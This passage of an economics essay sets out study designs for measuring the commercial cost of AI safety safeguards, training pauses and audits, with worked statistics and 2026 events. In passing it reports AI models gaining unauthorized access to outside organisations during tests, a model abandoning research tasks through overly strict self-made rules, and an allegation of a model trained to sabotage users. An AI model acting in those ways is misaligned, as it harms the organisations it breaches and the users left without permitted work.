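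An increase of a quarter of a point in the monthly cancellation rate is enough to matter. If 5% of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months. At 5.25%, the average falls to about 19 months, and on a $20 monthly plan the developer loses about $19 of the $400 it would have collected from each subscriber.

Most customers never ask for anything the safeguard would block, so including their accounts adds noise. If only 5% of accounts would ever trigger it, an overall rise of 0.25 percentage points means departures among those accounts rise by 5 points, from 5% to 10%. A study of those accounts alone needs about 430 in each group, after allowing for the higher variance at 10%. To find them, the company has to start with about 8,600 accounts in each group, a fourteenth of the original number.

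The company can identify these accounts by running the classifier in both groups but letting it block requests in only one. It should count an account as affected from the first request the classifier flags, because people who have been refused may then change what they ask, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

### Where rollouts go wrong

People move between accounts, which can bias the comparison. An engineer who meets a refusal at work may try the same request on a personal account that doesn't have the safeguard yet. If the safeguarded group makes 100 fewer requests and 20 of them reappear in the comparison group, the gap between the groups is 120, although the company would lose only 100 once every account had the safeguard. The experiment can also understate the loss, because someone with access to an account without the safeguard has less reason to cancel. The company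 can reduce both problems by assigning everyone in an organisation or household the same start date.

There are too few large business customers to reach the sample sizes above. Even if Anthropic could randomly split all of its roughly 11,900 largest customers into two groups, it could reliably detect only changes of about 1.1 points or more from a base of 5%. Many of these customers also sign long contracts, so few would decide whether to renew during the experiment.

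Usage is more informative than renewals here, because a customer can cut its usage long before its contract ends. The company can also adjust for each customer's earlier usage. If usage before and during the experiment has a correlation of 0.9, the adjustment leaves 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the original variance, so the experiment needs about a fifth as many customers.

The hardest problem is ethical. A developer that believes a filter prevents serious attacks shouldn't leave half its accounts without it in order to study subscriptions, and the possible victims haven't agreed to take part. The comparison group can instead keep the old safeguard, or the developer can randomise something that leaves everyone protected:

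- When engineers can't switch every customer over at once, a lottery can decide the order. Anthropic plans to introduce a new privacy system for business customers in phases, starting in the autumn of 2026. Nobody would wait longer on average if the company drew the order at random.
- The developer can vary the wording of a refusal. Some users could get a bare refusal and others an explanation and an offer of help from a weaker model. This measures how much of the damage comes from the way the system refuses.
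- It can introduce improvements at random. When Anthropic cut Fable's biology fallbacks by about 85%, it could have given the new classifier to a random half of accounts first. If the new version stopped dangerous requests as well as the old one did, the comparison would have shown what unnecessary refusals cost without removing anyone's protection.

The last design may be the best available, because a developer expects the change to please customers and has no commercial reason to avoid it.

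### Asking buyers to choose

A rollout measures reactions only to a safeguard that already exists, so researchers use choice experiments to learn what buyers would pay for one that hasn't been built. A respondent sees two hypothetical plans and picks one or neither, then repeats this with new combinations of features.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $20 | $26 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 90% | 88% |
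| Serious incidents found by an outside auditor last year | 3 | 0 |

A researcher uses many such choices to estimate how much each feature adds to a plan's appeal. If someone picks one of the two plans, the chance that it is B is 1/(1 + e^(−*D*)), where *D* is B's appeal minus A's. If each extra dollar subtracts 0.10 from a plan's appeal, each point of accuracy adds 0.15 and each incident subtracts 0.20, then *D* is −0.60 (price) − 0.30 (accuracy) + 0.60 (incidents) = −0.30, and about 43% pick Plan B.

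Dividing a feature's effect by the effect of a dollar gives the feature's value in dollars. One fewer incident is worth 0.20/0.10 = $2 a month, and one point of accuracy is worth $1.50. Plan B's clean record therefore adds $6 to its value and its lower accuracy subtracts $3, so Plan B could cost $23 and attract as many buyers as Plan A.

The closest published study is about privacy. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) gave 1,999 American users six choices each between plans that differed in price, human review of conversations, use of conversations for training, and sponsored content. Users placed the highest value on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations, at $11.20 a month. Zou excluded "neither" answers from these estimates, so the figure doesn't show how many people would refuse to buy any plan. The plan for *Consumer Choices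 over AI Assistant Services*, a registered American experiment, is to use "neither" answers to measure how many people choose an assistant at all.

Many people may not care much about ethical features. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested preferences for eleven principles among 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Privacy, fairness and transparency ranked highest. Safety was part of a broader principle of avoiding harm, which wasn't among the top three. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

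A reputation for safety might bring in more customers without letting a company charge each of them more. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something each month. The odds were 1.52 times as high for each step up in trust, which would raise a 50% chance of paying to 60%. Trust was not significantly linked to how much they would pay. These results are correlational, and people who already like AI may be more likely both to trust it and to buy it.

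The median amount in that survey was $8.99 a month for help at work and $5 or less for most other uses. Zou's respondents valued a single privacy feature at $11.20, which is oddly high by comparison. That may be because the two studies asked different people in different ways, but a developer would be unwise to set a price from either figure.

### Stated and actual choices

Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, and people who say they care about privacy often do little to protect it. Zou found that concern about privacy was nearly universal, and that users were more likely to act if they knew what the provider did with their data. If the same applies to safety, buyers who value a good safety record might not act on it because they never hear of it. Zou also found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who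 knew of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that users come to trust Claude through experience, though people who already trusted it may have been more likely to choose it.

Researchers can narrow the gap by using real money. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. A participant bids for access to an AI tool, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays that price rather than the bid.

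This makes an honest bid the best one. Someone who values access at $6 but bids $4 will miss a $1 gain if the price is $5. If they bid $8, they may have to pay $7 and lose $1. *PRISM-X* (2026) follows a similar rule for weekly AI subscriptions, except that the price is the researchers' own cost of providing the service. A safety version could give every participant an ordinary subscription and take bids to upgrade to one with an extra, working safeguard.

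In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak. The average bid was close to the financially best amount, and people who used the personalised AI bid more than that. This is encouraging for developers that invest in security, but the label removed all risk of a leak, and no auditor could promise that a frontier model will never cause serious harm.

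In all these privacy studies, the buyer is also the person protected, whereas a filter against biological weapons mainly protects other people. If customers would pay little for such a filter, that would show only that they don't expect to benefit much from it themselves. Consumer surveys miss much of the market, since businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue. Their purchasing departments may also give legal risk more weight than individual subscribers would.

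### Pauses and reputations

A company can use rollouts and choice experiments to estimate the financial effect of a safeguard, but not of a pause in training. A pause like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 delays the next model for every customer at once, so no group of accounts is left for comparison. Buyers could say in a survey whether they admire a developer that paused, but they can't reliably say whether they would switch to a rival's better model that doesn't exist yet.

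The value of a reputation built over years is just as hard to measure, because customers in both groups of a rollout read the same news about the company. Suppose a safeguard improves the company's reputation enough to raise usage by 2% in both groups, but its refusals lower usage by 1% in the group that has it. The experiment will show a loss of about 1%, although the safeguard has raised usage by about 1% even in the group that has it.

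## Comparisons across AI companies

Measuring what a pause in training cost a developer requires comparing that developer with others. Only a few companies train frontier models, so it is hard to rule out luck. They also sell to the same customers, so one developer's caution can change its rivals' sales as well as its own.

### Six developers and twenty arrangements

Suppose three of six developers delay a release for extra testing. Over the next six months, sales grow by 7%, 8% and 9% a month at those three and by 10%, 11% and 12% at the other three. Sales grew more slowly at every developer that delayed than at any that didn't, by an average of 3 percentage points a month.

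A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If the delays made no difference, the six growth rates would have been the same whichever three developers had delayed. The researcher can then recalculate the gap for every group of three. There are 20 groups, and only the real one trails the other developers by as much as 3 points, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

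This is the strongest result these six companies could give, and its p-value of 0.05 only just reaches the usual threshold. Most studies use a two-sided test, which also counts gaps in the opposite direction and would double the p-value to 0.10. A small change in the data would have the same effect. If the developers that grew by 9% and 10% had swapped growth rates, two of the 20 possible groups would show a gap at least as large as the real one.

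| Developers | Number that delay | Possible groups | Lowest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 12 | 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

Extra years of data make each growth rate more precise, but they add no new groups if the same three developers remain the cautious ones. The test also assumes that every group of three was equally likely to delay, but developers choose whether to delay. OpenAI, for example, paused after its agents had broken into another company, and the break-in alone could have reduced its sales.

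### Where the lost customers go

Comparisons between AI companies also suffer from interference, meaning that one company's safety spending can change its rivals' results. Studying more companies would only partly solve this. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and one falls to 45% because it spends more on safety, while its rival rises to 55%. A researcher who uses the rival's share to estimate what the first developer's share would have been without the spending will report a loss of 10 percentage points, although the true loss is 5. If a law made both developers spend the same amount, both might stay at 50%.

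The exaggeration is smaller with six equal developers. Suppose that when only one developer is cautious, it loses 5 points of market share and each of its five rivals gains 1 point, and that these effects add up when several developers are cautious.

| Cautious developers out of six | Change for each cautious developer | Change for each of the others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 points | +1 point | 6 points |
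| 3 | −3 points | +3 points | 6 points |
| 5 | −1 point | +5 points | 6 points |
| 6 | 0 | – | – |

The gap is 6 points in the first three rows, but a cautious developer loses five times as much in the first row as in the third. A study that reports only the gap can't distinguish these cases. A developer deciding whether to act alone needs the figure in the first row, while a legislator considering a rule for all developers needs the figure in the last row.

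### Laws that bind only some developers

A law that bound some developers and exempted others would at least stop them from choosing which group they are in. California's SB-53 has two cut-offs. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models have heavier duties if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

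New York originally defined a large developer by computing power. An amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue line (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*) and also uses the 10²⁶ figure (New York State Senate, text of the amendment). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the only one of the three laws that requires annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

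Developers voluntarily sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | Main date | Cut-off for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB-53 | 1 January 2026 | $500 million in revenue the year before |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same |
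| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Voluntary; safety chapter covers models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations |

Regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, needs many companies with revenue close to $500 million. Anthropic earned that much in less than three days in the third quarter of 2026. Developers that belong to large companies, such as Google DeepMind, are far above the cut-off because affiliates' revenue counts. A young company funded by investors could fall just below it. If annual revenue growth has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, detecting a 10-point drop in growth with 80% power requires 2 × 7.84 × (40/10)², or about 250 companies on each side. Bengio and colleagues counted only twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

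A before-and-after comparison with developers outside these states wouldn't work either. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws cover any developer whose models are available to users there, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. Researchers could instead wait for smaller developers to grow large enough to be covered, which would happen in different years. But the newly covered companies would then be the fast-growing ones, so the law might appear to increase sales.

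Meta declined to sign the European code in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. But with only one non-signer among six developers, the lowest possible p-value is 0.17. Meta also still has to obey the AI Act.

Even with enough companies to compare, studying these laws might reveal little, because they require little that the leading developers weren't already doing. California's legislators wrote in SB-53 that the major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily. The maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have expected a requirement that also applied to their rivals to cost them little, or they may already have been doing most of what it required.

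The laws are more useful to researchers as a source of dates. Under SB-53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and every new frontier model needs a public report that includes its release date. Incidents are harder to study. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the annual summary that starts in 2027 will be anonymous, so researchers can't match an incident to one company's sales. A model's break-in may not count as a critical incident if it hurts nobody.

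Close shareholder votes won't provide the missing evidence. Anthropic has given its co-founders a class of shares with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so a proposal they oppose can't narrowly pass.

### Share prices since 19 November

Event studies of Anthropic's safety decisions became possible in principle when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The shares closed that day at $97.17. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) values the company at that price at $1.27 trillion counting the shares outstanding, or $1.75 trillion including those it may still have to issue. By 4 December the shares had reached $126, which valued the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), a German report for investors.

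If a company's share price ordinarily moves by 3% a day, a single event has to move it by about 6% to stand out. For Anthropic, a 6% move was worth $76 billion in market value at the first close and $100 billion on 4 December.

A 3% standard deviation is probably too low for Anthropic's shares. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that they fell 6% before the market opened on the second day. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports that they rose 8.3% on 3 December and had gained about 32% in a week. With a standard deviation of 5%, the smallest noticeable move is 9.8%, or $163 billion at the 4 December value. An effect would have to be about 14%, or $232 billion, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

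There has been plenty of datable safety news, but little of it arrived when a share price could respond to it alone.

| Date in 2026 | News | Problem for an event study |
|---|---|---|
| End of July | Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organisations during tests | Anthropic wasn't listed |
| 10 September | Press report of a fourth such case | Anthropic wasn't listed |
| 19 November | The chief executive promised to take as long as necessary over safety | No earlier market price |
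| 23 November | Anthropic opened a new misuse-monitoring system to businesses | Other news moved AI shares sharply |
| 28 November | Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage users' work and admitted to past hidden safeguards | A Saturday, with other critical news |

The first two dates come from CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* and Muncaster (2026), *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. On listing day, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*), which is the kind of promise an event study would ideally test. The shares then fell 13% between the opening and the close. But they had no market price before that morning,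 so any effect of the promise can't be separated from investors working out what the company was worth.

The new monitoring system described in Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* came out on a day when Anthropic's shares fell, while AI infrastructure shares surged because Jensen Huang was returning to Nvidia. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, links the fall to the company's governance and the supply of its shares. A researcher who knew only the date of the safety announcement might have blamed the safeguards for the fall.

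The weekend news has a similar problem, because two stories about Anthropic appeared on the same day. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian report, covers the company's denial that it trained Claude to sabotage users. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) covers its break with parts of the AI safety movement. Any reaction on Monday would combine responses to both stories.

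The most informative price movement so far followed news about OpenAI. On the evening of 3 December, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was almost 20% short of its revenue target. Anthropic's shares fell in overnight trading but closed 4.1% higher the next day, while Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD lost about 8%. Anthropic's abnormal return was about 12% if its shares normally move one for one with chipmakers' shares, and about 4% if they move independently. Its shares had traded on only eleven days, too few to tell which is right. News that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 index also came out on the evening of 3 December and could explain part of the rise.

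This episode suggests a way to use interference between companies as evidence. OpenAI has no listed shares, but its decisions can affect Anthropic's share price. If OpenAI announces a pause and Anthropic's shares rise relative to the market, investors probably expect customers to switch to Anthropic. If Anthropic's shares fall as well, investors may expect stricter regulation or damage to the whole industry's reputation. Measuring the paused company and its rival together would give more information about competitive position than either price alone.

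It will take time to find dates free of other events that move Anthropic's share price. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* gives 14 and 21 December as the days Anthropic enters two major indexes, when index funds have to buy its shares. SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100. After Anthropic enters the indexes, investors who have been barred from selling its shares will be able to sell them in stages around its first earnings reports.

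Older companies offer more events to study. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in promotional material. Microsoft had presented a competing AI search product the day before, which could also explain the fall. Pooling 100 incidents at listed companies that use AI would reduce the effect of such coincidences, but it wouldn't show what preventing the incidents costs.

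### Pauses and weighted comparison groups

Sales and usage reflect customers' decisions more directly than share prices do. To estimate what a developer's sales and usage would have been without a pause, researchers can use a synthetic control, which is an average of other companies weighted to match the developer's trends in sales and usage before the pause.

Suppose usage had been growing by 5% a week at the developer that paused, 2% at company B and 6% at company C. A mixture of 25% B and 75% C would also have grown by 5% a week. In the weeks being studied, weekly growth is 3% at the paused developer, 1% at B and 5% at C. The mixture grows by 4%, so the estimated effect is −1 percentage point a week. Comparing the developer with B alone would have given an estimate of +2 points, and comparing it with C alone would have given −2.

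The method assumes that the mixture of comparison companies would have kept matching the developer without the pause. To check whether the estimated effect could be due to chance, researchers repeat the analysis as if each comparison company had paused instead, and compare the resulting effects with the developer's. With five comparison companies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, as in the permutation test, and reaching 0.05 requires nineteen. When the comparison companies are rivals, they gain customers that the developer loses, which exaggerates the estimated loss. Companies that sell unrelated software avoid this problem, but their usage is less likely to follow demand for AI.

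OpenAI is the obvious company to examine. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely more than two months earlier, according to a *Journal* report cited in *Anthropic Aktie*. Those two months followed its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so the stagnation could be a delayed cost of caution that wasn't visible in September. But the newspaper attributes it to the lukewarm reception of a later model, GPT-6.2. A synthetic control can estimate how far OpenAI fell behind the mixture of comparison companies, but not how much of the shortfall came from shelving Astra and how much from GPT-6.2's reception.

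The revenue figures are also in doubt. If OpenAI's revenue was just under $50 billion at the end of September, Axios's figure of nearly $70 billion for the same date was about $20 billion too high. Revenue would then have grown by at most about a quarter since mid-August, rather than the three-quarters that the earlier reports implied. An error that size would hide almost any plausible effect of a two-week pause.

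Outsiders can also get the date of a safeguard wrong. Anthropic has admitted that for the first two days after Fable 5 came out in June, it secretly restricted some requests about building advanced AI models, with no fallback to another model. The company ended the restriction on 10 June and estimates that it affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on total sales must have been tiny, but a bigger hidden restriction could shift usage weeks before outsiders knew about it.

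Even a visible decline in usage after a release may have little to do with deliberate safety work. The same Russian report says that in a test of open-ended research, Mythos 5.2, released in November, stopped without running the experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. Anthropic attributes customers' complaints about unfinished work to a model that follows its own made-up rules too strictly. It separately trained the 5.2 models to hold back some abilities that could speed up the creation of new AI systems. A fall in usage after November would therefore reflect both the unintended strictness and the deliberate limits on ability.

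The government's suspension of Fable 5 in June may be the best case for this design, because Anthropic didn't choose it and its dates are clear. Weekly data from companies that route requests to different developers' models could show how many customers left during the suspension and how many returned. Customers of these routing companies can switch developers unusually easily, so the result would probably overstate the loss among large businesses with contracts. It would also measure the effect of withdrawing a product people already used, which may annoy them more than a delayed release would.

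### Audits in random order

Thousands of companies use AI models in their own services, so a study of these companies can avoid the problem of having too few firms to compare. A regulator, an insurer or a large purchaser could plan to audit the companies' AI systems in random order over two years. Researchers could then compare companies audited in the first year with those still waiting, as the Californian and federal studies did with workplaces. The auditors would check, for instance, whether a bank's chatbot can leak customer records, and follow up until the bank had fixed the faults they found.

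If changes in annual sales have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, detecting a 5% loss takes about 560 companies in each group. That assumes every chosen company gets an audit and no others do. If being chosen raised a company's chance of an audit by only 56 percentage points, as in the federal trial, each group would need 560/0.56², or about 1,800, companies.

Researchers can also use the lottery to measure interference. They could divide the deployers into separate markets, such as dental clinics in different cities, and randomly assign auditors to visit none, half or all of the clinics in each city. Suppose that in half-audited cities, sales fall by 2% at audited clinics and rise by 2% at the rest, while average sales in fully audited cities are the same as in cities without audits. An audit would then cost a clinic 2% of its sales when only half its rivals are audited, but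 nothing when all of them are.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013) to study help for young French jobseekers. They varied the share of jobseekers offered help by area, and found that those who got it gained partly at the expense of those who didn't. Assigning whole markets at random requires a larger sample, because businesses in the same city tend to have good and bad years together.

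Anthropic's new monitoring system could help measure harm. When it detects possible misuse, it creates a record with a harm category and a case status for the customer's security team to review. Auditors could count confirmed cases the same way at every company that uses the system. They would have to compare only companies that had it before the lottery, because a company that installs it after an audit will find more misuse simply by looking for it.

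An audit of a clinic's chatbot provides little evidence about a race to train the best model. Companies that deploy AI resemble the travel agencies in Tsoy's market model, because their safety work protects their own customers and rivals can't permanently overtake them in a month. The audits would help estimate what the safety work costs and how buyers respond to it, but not how much being first is worth.

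### A coin toss for extra testing

Several developers could test the value of releasing early by randomising a small delay. Each would pair its minor releases in advance. When one model in a pair was ready, a coin toss would decide whether it or its partner waited 14 days for additional tests. No model would get less testing than its developer had planned, so the ethical problem would be much smaller than in an experiment that withholds a safeguard from some customers.

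This also creates far more possible arrangements than there are companies, since ten pairs can be arranged in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If the release that waited sold worse in nine of the ten pairs, the one-sided p-value would be 11/1,024, or about 0.01. The Fable line had new versions in June, September and November 2026. At that pace, five developers could complete ten pairs in about a year.

The researchers would count revenue for 60 days from the date each model was ready, whether or not the company delayed its release. Suppose a new version raises revenue by 5% as soon as it is released. A 14-day delay would then lower revenue over the 60 days by 5% × 14/60, or about 1.2%, if every customer still bought as soon as the model was released. A loss well above that would suggest that some customers went to a rival and stayed there.

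Small losses would still be hard to detect. If revenue differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 5% from unrelated causes, ten pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 4.4%. Detecting a 2% loss would take about fifty pairs, or five years at the same pace. The design also covers only short delays to minor versions. A developer that waited six months to release a model far ahead of its rivals might lose much more, and no company is likely to make that decision at random.

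### The designs in order

This ranking puts the chance of a trustworthy answer soon ahead of closeness to the question of a long pause.

| Rank | Design | What it would estimate | Key assumption | Feasibility at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audits in random order | Cost of enforced safety work at companies that use AI, alone and when rivals do it too | Auditors follow the lottery; markets are separate | High, if a regulator, insurer or purchaser agrees |
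| 2 | Coin toss for extra testing | Sales lost by a developer that delays a minor release | Developers obey the toss and rivals don't learn of it early | Technically easy; developers have to volunteer |
| 3 | Synthetic control | Sales lost after one pause, suspension or incident | The mixture would have kept matching the developer | Possible now, with poor data and few comparison companies |
| 4 | Event study | Investors' expectations about shareholders' gains and losses | No other news; a known normal return | Only very large effects; better after a year of trading |
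| 5 | Cut-offs in AI laws | Effect of the extra legal duties near $500 million in revenue | Companies can't choose their side of the line | Too few companies |

The two best designs complement each other. Researchers can use the audits to test whether a cost disappears when everyone bears it, and the coin toss to test whether a developer loses customers by waiting.

### A protocol

People who expect caution to be expensive and people who expect it to be profitable should write the protocol together. Before any coin toss, they would register their hypotheses, the main outcome and the size of loss they consider important. The main hypothesis could be that an extra 14 days of testing lowers revenue over the 60-day window by more than 2%. A purely temporary loss would be 1.2% in the example, so a loss above 2% would suggest a weaker competitive position rather than just postponed sales. If the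 first releases raise revenue by much more than 5%, the margin can be adjusted using a formula everyone agreed on beforehand.

They would also need one definition of safety investment, which counts only what a developer would not have committed anyway. Anthropic's published figure for safety computing covers a single sample week. Under the protocol, an outside body would choose the weeks at random after they had ended, so no developer could schedule its safety work for the weeks that count. From 2028, the auditors that Illinois requires could check the entries. The record should include the serious faults found during the extra days of testing, because a delay that finds none is a waste even if it costs little.

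Developers won't hand weekly sales figures to their rivals, and doing so might break antitrust law. A university data centre or a national statistics office could hold the data and run the researchers' code on them, releasing only estimates, after a delay of some months. It would have to check even the averages before releasing them, because if only two developers take part, each can work out the other's sales from the average and its own.

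The researchers should publish the results of every reasonable analysis, as Berchicci and King did with their 3,200 models, and should fix the list of analyses in advance. The list would include different windows, different ways of allowing for earlier growth, and versions with and without releases that coincided with an incident. One would be the main analysis, and the rest would be checks on it.

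With the 2% margin, the participants could agree beforehand on how to read the main estimate.

| Average loss of revenue (95% interval) | What it would count for |
|---|---|
| 5% (3% to 7%) | Delay weakens a developer's position |
| 0.5% (−0.5% to 1.5%) | A developer can afford this much caution |
| 1% (−2% to 4%) | Neither side |

The last row matters most in the first year, when ten pairs would usually give an interval several points wide. Anyone who wants to believe that caution costs companies nothing will be tempted to report such a wide interval as "no significant effect", even though it is compatible with a loss of twice the margin.

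The audits would test whether the cost of safety work depends on rivals doing it too. If audited companies lose sales where only half their rivals face an audit, but not where all of them do, the result supports the view that acting alone is expensive and common rules are needed. If they lose as much when everyone is audited, the cost comes from the safety work itself, and coordination won't remove it. If they gain in both cases, the Porter hypothesis would have its best support so far, at least for companies that use AI.

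In Amodei's "race to the top", the leader pays at first, so testing the idea requires a separate prediction. On the day a developer adopts a costly precaution, it could register how many rivals it expects to follow within a year and what share of the precaution's cost it expects them to bear. Rivals that publish a similar document without spending anything wouldn't count. The leader would still be paying alone if rivals repeatedly failed to adopt the expensive part, but if they repeatedly adopted it without a law forcing them to, that would be evidence that one company's caution can change the industry.
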